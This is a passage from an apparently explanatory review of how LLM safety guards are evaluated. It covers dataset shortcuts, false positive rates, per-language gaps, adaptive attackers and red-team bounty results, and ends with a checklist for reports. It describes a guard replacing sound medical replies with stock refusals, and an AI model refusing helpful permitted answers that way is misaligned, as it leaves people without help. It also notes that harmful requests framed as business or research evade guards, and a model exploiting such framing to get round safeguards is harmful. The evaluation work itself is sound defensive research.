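The probe had probably learned to recognise the datasets. Six of them contain only attacks and five contain only harmless text, so a probe can label an office email harmless from its formatting, regardless of what the email asks for. A second classifier, trained to identify each item's dataset, was right 96.6% of the time. Some of the drop in AUC could come from combining the scores of separately trained probes, which may use different scales. But accuracy on individual datasets also fell, by between 1 and 25 percentage points on the six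 datasets that had their own test sets. Standard remedies, such as reweighting training examples, did not close the gap.

In *CorrectGuard*, Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman (2026) ran three finished guards on 13 datasets. With each dataset counted equally, the guards missed 46% to 59% of the harmful items and flagged 6% to 10% of the harmless ones. Qwen3Guard missed 46%, although it does very well on HarmBench. Four of the datasets contain hidden prompt injections, which probably explains some of the misses, because content guards mainly learn to recognise harmful requests.

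Faulkner and colleagues wanted to find a guard's mistakes where privacy rules stop staff from reading users' messages. They gave GPT-5.4 ten examples of right and wrong verdicts from other datasets and asked it whether each new verdict was right. For Granite Guardian, an IBM guard, GPT-5.4 answered correctly 84% of the time, while assuming the guard is always right would be correct 58% of the time. For Qwen3Guard, the best version of this method raised the share of correct answers from 68% to 79%. GPT-5.4 is much more capable than these guards, so some of the gain may come from its judging the text afresh.

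Smaller models that gave a probability for each verdict were useful for ranking the verdicts. The best could pick out between 37.5% and 52% of a guard's verdicts with an error rate of 15%, though choosing the cut-off required labels from the held-out data. The probabilities were poorly calibrated, with an expected calibration error of at least 0.2. Faulkner and colleagues therefore recommend using the method to decide which verdicts to check again, but not to estimate a guard's overall accuracy. Estimating that accuracy still requires some labelled traffic.

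Completely new attacks are a harder test. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) compared ten guards on 1,300 prompts from public collections and 145 new ones. Many of the new prompts present a harmful request as business or research. Qwen3Guard's accuracy fell from 91.0% on the public prompts to 33.8% on the new ones, where the margin of error was about 8 points.

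Part of the reported drop for some guards has nothing to do with new attacks. Harmless prompts made up 38% of the public set but only 7% of the new one, and a guard that rarely flags anything gets most harmless prompts right. Llama Guard 3 8B, for instance, caught 21.8% of all the harmful prompts and passed 97.3% of the harmless ones. With those same rates on both sets, its accuracy would be

public prompts: 0.615 × 21.8% + 0.385 × 97.3% = 50.9%

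new prompts: 0.931 × 21.8% + 0.069 × 97.3% = 27.0%

Young reports 51.1% and 24.8% for this guard, so nearly all of its 26-point drop comes from the change in the mix of prompts. Qwen3Guard's drop mostly reflects worse detection, since its figures imply that it caught about 90% of the harmful public prompts and between 29% and 36% of the harmful new ones.

The guards may not always have been wrong. In one of the new prompts, someone claiming to work for a supplier asks how to get access to a company's vendor database. This could be the start of a fraud, but many companies would want a chatbot to answer it. Young's annotators agreed closely on the labels, but that shows only that they applied the same policy. Young also wrote the prompts in styles expected to succeed, so the 33.8% is not an estimate of how the guard would do on typical new attacks.

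*GuardNet* (2026) reports that a Protect AI detector had an F1 of 1.000 on a test that overlapped with public data and 0.000 on 200 prompts from JailbreakBench. The paper attributes the drop to memorisation, but the detector could have scored zero without having memorised anything, because it was built to recognise prompt injections and the JailbreakBench set consists largely of plain harmful requests and similar harmless ones. A test on unseen data therefore needs to change the source of the prompts while keeping the guard's task the same.

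### Comparing guards at the same false positive rate

Li and colleagues ran four guards on their dangerous medical questions and on 1,000 harmless questions from a medical exam.

| Guard | Dangerous questions flagged | Exam questions flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 98.6% | 7.4% |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 98.5% | 5.3% |
| Granite Guardian 3.2 3B | 97.5% | 3.8% |
| OpenAI's moderation service | 46.0% | 0.2% |

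Llama Guard caught more than twice as many dangerous questions as OpenAI's service, but it raised 37 times as many false alarms. The table doesn't show how much of this difference comes from the thresholds. To compare the guards fairly, a tester would adjust each threshold until both guards flag the same share of the same harmless questions, and then compare detection rates.

A deployer can make a rough estimate from *d′*, which is 3.6 for Llama Guard and 2.8 for OpenAI's service. If the scores follow the bell curves that *d′* assumes, Llama Guard would catch about 78% of the dangerous questions at a false positive rate of 0.2%. It would still be ahead, but by much less than in the table. Estimates this far into the tail of a curve are unreliable, so a deployer should measure the rate directly.

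Differences of a few points in this table may not mean much either. The false positive rates in an appendix are 6.4% for Llama Guard and 1.3% for ShieldGemma. According to the paper, ShieldGemma blocked 1,044 of the 1,100 dangerous questions, which is 94.9%, not 98.5%.

Fomin matched false positive rates when comparing probes with Llama Guard and Prompt Guard 2, and found that the probes did better on hidden injections and attacks on agents. Two other detectors ran at their default settings, so their results are harder to compare.

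The refusal rate also depends on the choice of harmless text. Cunningham and colleagues set two systems, a pair of input and output classifiers and an exchange classifier, to each refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. On Anthropic's own traffic, the pair refused almost twice as many requests as the exchange classifier.

### Languages and subjects

An average can hide a language in which a guard barely works. Khan, Dogan and colleagues (2026), in *To Lie or Not to Lie?*, wrote 440 templates that ask for articles based on false claims, such as a vaccine from a certain country causing infertility. They translated the templates into eight languages and filled in names from 195 countries, which produced over 83,000 prompts per language. Llama Guard 3 8B flagged these shares:

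| Language | Prompts flagged |
|---|---|
| Urdu | 50.3% |
| Arabic | 46.7% |
| English | 42.6% |
| Nepali | 42.2% |
| French | 37.8% |
| Turkish | 33.8% |
| Farsi | 31.9% |
| Igbo | 9.1% |

The average is 36.8%, four times the rate for Igbo. Since the prompts have the same meaning in every language, their content can't explain the gap. Chance can't either, although the effective sample is smaller than the number of prompts, because prompts that differ only in the name of a country are not independent tests. If the guard reacts mostly to the claim, the margin of error for English is closer to the 5 percentage points given by 440 templates than to the 0.3 points that 83,000 independent prompts would give.

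The overall rates are low partly because of what the guard's policy covers. Khan and colleagues credit Llama Guard 3's defamation category for most of the model's improvement over earlier versions, but a false claim about the economy may not defame anyone. The study also had no harmless prompts for comparison, so the higher rate in Urdu could mean that the guard detects more misinformation in Urdu, or that it flags more Urdu text of any kind.

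Results also vary by subject. The small version of Llama Guard 3 flagged 98.6% of Li and colleagues' dangerous questions but only 57.6% of the harmful prompts in Young's test. Its false positive rate was 7.4% on the medical exam questions and 35.9% on Young's harmless prompts. The two studies also differed in how they prompted the guard and interpreted its answers, so the subject may not explain the whole gap. A deployer can't assume that either study's rates apply to a banking assistant, for example.

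The best test for a particular use is to run the complete system. Li and colleagues put Llama Guard in front of several models and judged the final replies to the dangerous questions. They also scored the replies for "safe helpfulness", which means leaving out the harmful details but giving sound medical guidance, such as advice to see a doctor.

| Target model | Unsafe replies, alone → with Llama Guard | Safe helpfulness (0 to 100), alone → with Llama Guard |
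|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.6% → 0.1% | 96.2 → 1.3 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 38.9% → 0.1% | 65.3 → 1.3 |
| OpenBioLLM-8B (a medical model) | 61.8% → 0.1% | 37.6 → 1.3 |

The guard prevented about 680 unsafe replies from OpenBioLLM but only about 16 from Llama. Llama already handled most of the questions well, and the guard replaced nearly all of its careful answers with a stock refusal. Someone who asks about a lethal dose because they are thinking of suicide would get no advice on where to find help.

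The detection rate accounts for almost all of the fall to 1.3. Llama Guard let through 1.4% of the questions, and 1.4% of 96.2 is 1.3. The deployer might recover much of the lost helpfulness without changing the guard, by adding a crisis line or advice to contact a doctor to the refusal message. The deployer could not have identified the problem or this fix from the detection rate alone.

### Attackers who respond to the defence

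The tests above use fixed prompts, but a real attacker can change a request that fails. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, found that most of twelve published defences, including an optimised defence prompt, did far worse against attackers who adapted to them than their developers had reported.

When attackers can keep trying, the effort they need to succeed is more informative than the share of attempts that fail. Cunningham and colleagues therefore report the number of serious guardrail failures that paid testers found per query, where a serious failure is an attack that worked on most of eight target questions. The intervals below assume that these failures occur independently and at a constant rate.

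| System | Queries | Serious failures | Failures per 100,000 queries | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 1.9 | 1.0 to 3.2 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.9 | 0.1 to 3.2 |
| Two-stage cascade | 569,000 | 5 | 0.9 | 0.3 to 2.1 |
| Final system, with a probe | 198,000 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.01 to 2.8 |

The exchange classifier's rate was less than half that of the earlier pair, but the comparison is imprecise because the uncertainty depends mainly on the number of failures, not the number of queries, and there were only 15 failures. If the two systems were equally hard to break, two or fewer of those failures would still come from the exchange classifier about a quarter of the time. The 95% interval for the ratio of the earlier pair's rate to the exchange classifier's runs from about 0.5 to 19, so the earlier pair could be much weaker or somewhat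 stronger.

The three newer systems together had eight failures in 993,000 queries, which is stronger evidence than the final system's single failure. If the three were no harder to break than the earlier pair, a result this good would occur about 4.5% of the time.

Combining them assumes that a query represents the same amount of effort in each campaign, which is doubtful. For the cascade and the final system, Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions, gave testers sample questions with marking criteria, and stopped deducting credits for queries. The marking criteria should have made each query more productive. Testers may also have sent more careless queries once they no longer used up credits, which would lower the failure rate without making the system any safer. The earlier pair protected Claude Sonnet 3.7 and the exchange classifier protected Claude Opus 4, though Cunningham and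 colleagues doubt that the change of model had much effect.

Time is another measure of effort, and arguably a better one for an attacker who needs to succeed only once. The tester who found the one serious failure in the final system estimated that it took 30 hours. This was the longest time to a first serious failure among the four systems, but still less than a working week.

The results also depend on who the testers are. Nobody in the bounty programme found an attack on the two-stage cascade that got sufficiently detailed answers to all eight questions. Experts outside the programme did, though they needed substantial effort and automated tools. Any figure for the effort an attack took should therefore be accompanied by a description of the testers' skills and tools.

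### What a complete report contains

The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* sets out five steps for developers who want to show that their safeguards prevent misuse:

1. State what the safeguards must achieve and against whom. A usage policy that forbids cyberattacks, for example, becomes a requirement that the safeguards prevent users from carrying them out with the model.
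2. List the safeguards, including those that keep some people from getting access and those that keep the defences working over time.
3. Gather evidence from attacks by skilled testers, fixed test sets and automated attacks, and have outsiders collect or review some of it.
4. Plan regular reassessments, since new jailbreaks can weaken a defence that was once adequate.
5. Decide whether the evidence and the plan are sufficient, write down why, and share the reasoning with outside reviewers.

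Stating the requirement first makes it harder to choose a flattering measure afterwards. If a failure takes 30 hours to find, a guard meant to deter casual misuse might still pass, but one meant to stop a determined group from building a weapon would not. The institute's follow-up, *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, gives an example of a safety case, a structured argument that the safeguards are good enough for a particular system.

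For a guardrail, a report that lets a deployer judge whether the rates will hold should contain:

- **The system tested:** the versions of the guard and target model, the guard's prompt and threshold, and what happens after a flag. It should also explain how the test counted unusable answers. Two guards in Young's study sometimes answered the harmful request instead of classifying it, in 13.6% and 11.1% of their responses.
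- **Counts as well as percentages:** the numbers of harmful and harmless items, how many of each the guard flagged, and the intervals around the rates. If the items came from templates, the number of templates matters too.
- **Results at several thresholds,** with precision at a realistic base rate.
- **Results for the complete system:** harmful replies, false refusals, cost and delay, next to the same figures for the target model alone.
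- **The judge:** who or what decided which replies were harmful, how often people agreed, and whether the guard and the judge share a model or training data.
- **The source of the test items:** which collections the developer used for training or tuning, and separate results for sources and types of attack that the developer held out.
- **Results for each language and subject** the product will handle, including the worst ones.
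- **Attacks by people who knew about the defence:** their skills, tools, pay and access, the queries and hours they spent, what counted as a serious failure, and how long the first one took to find.
- **The date of the test and the changes that would require a new one,** such as a different target model, an edited guard prompt or a new type of attack.
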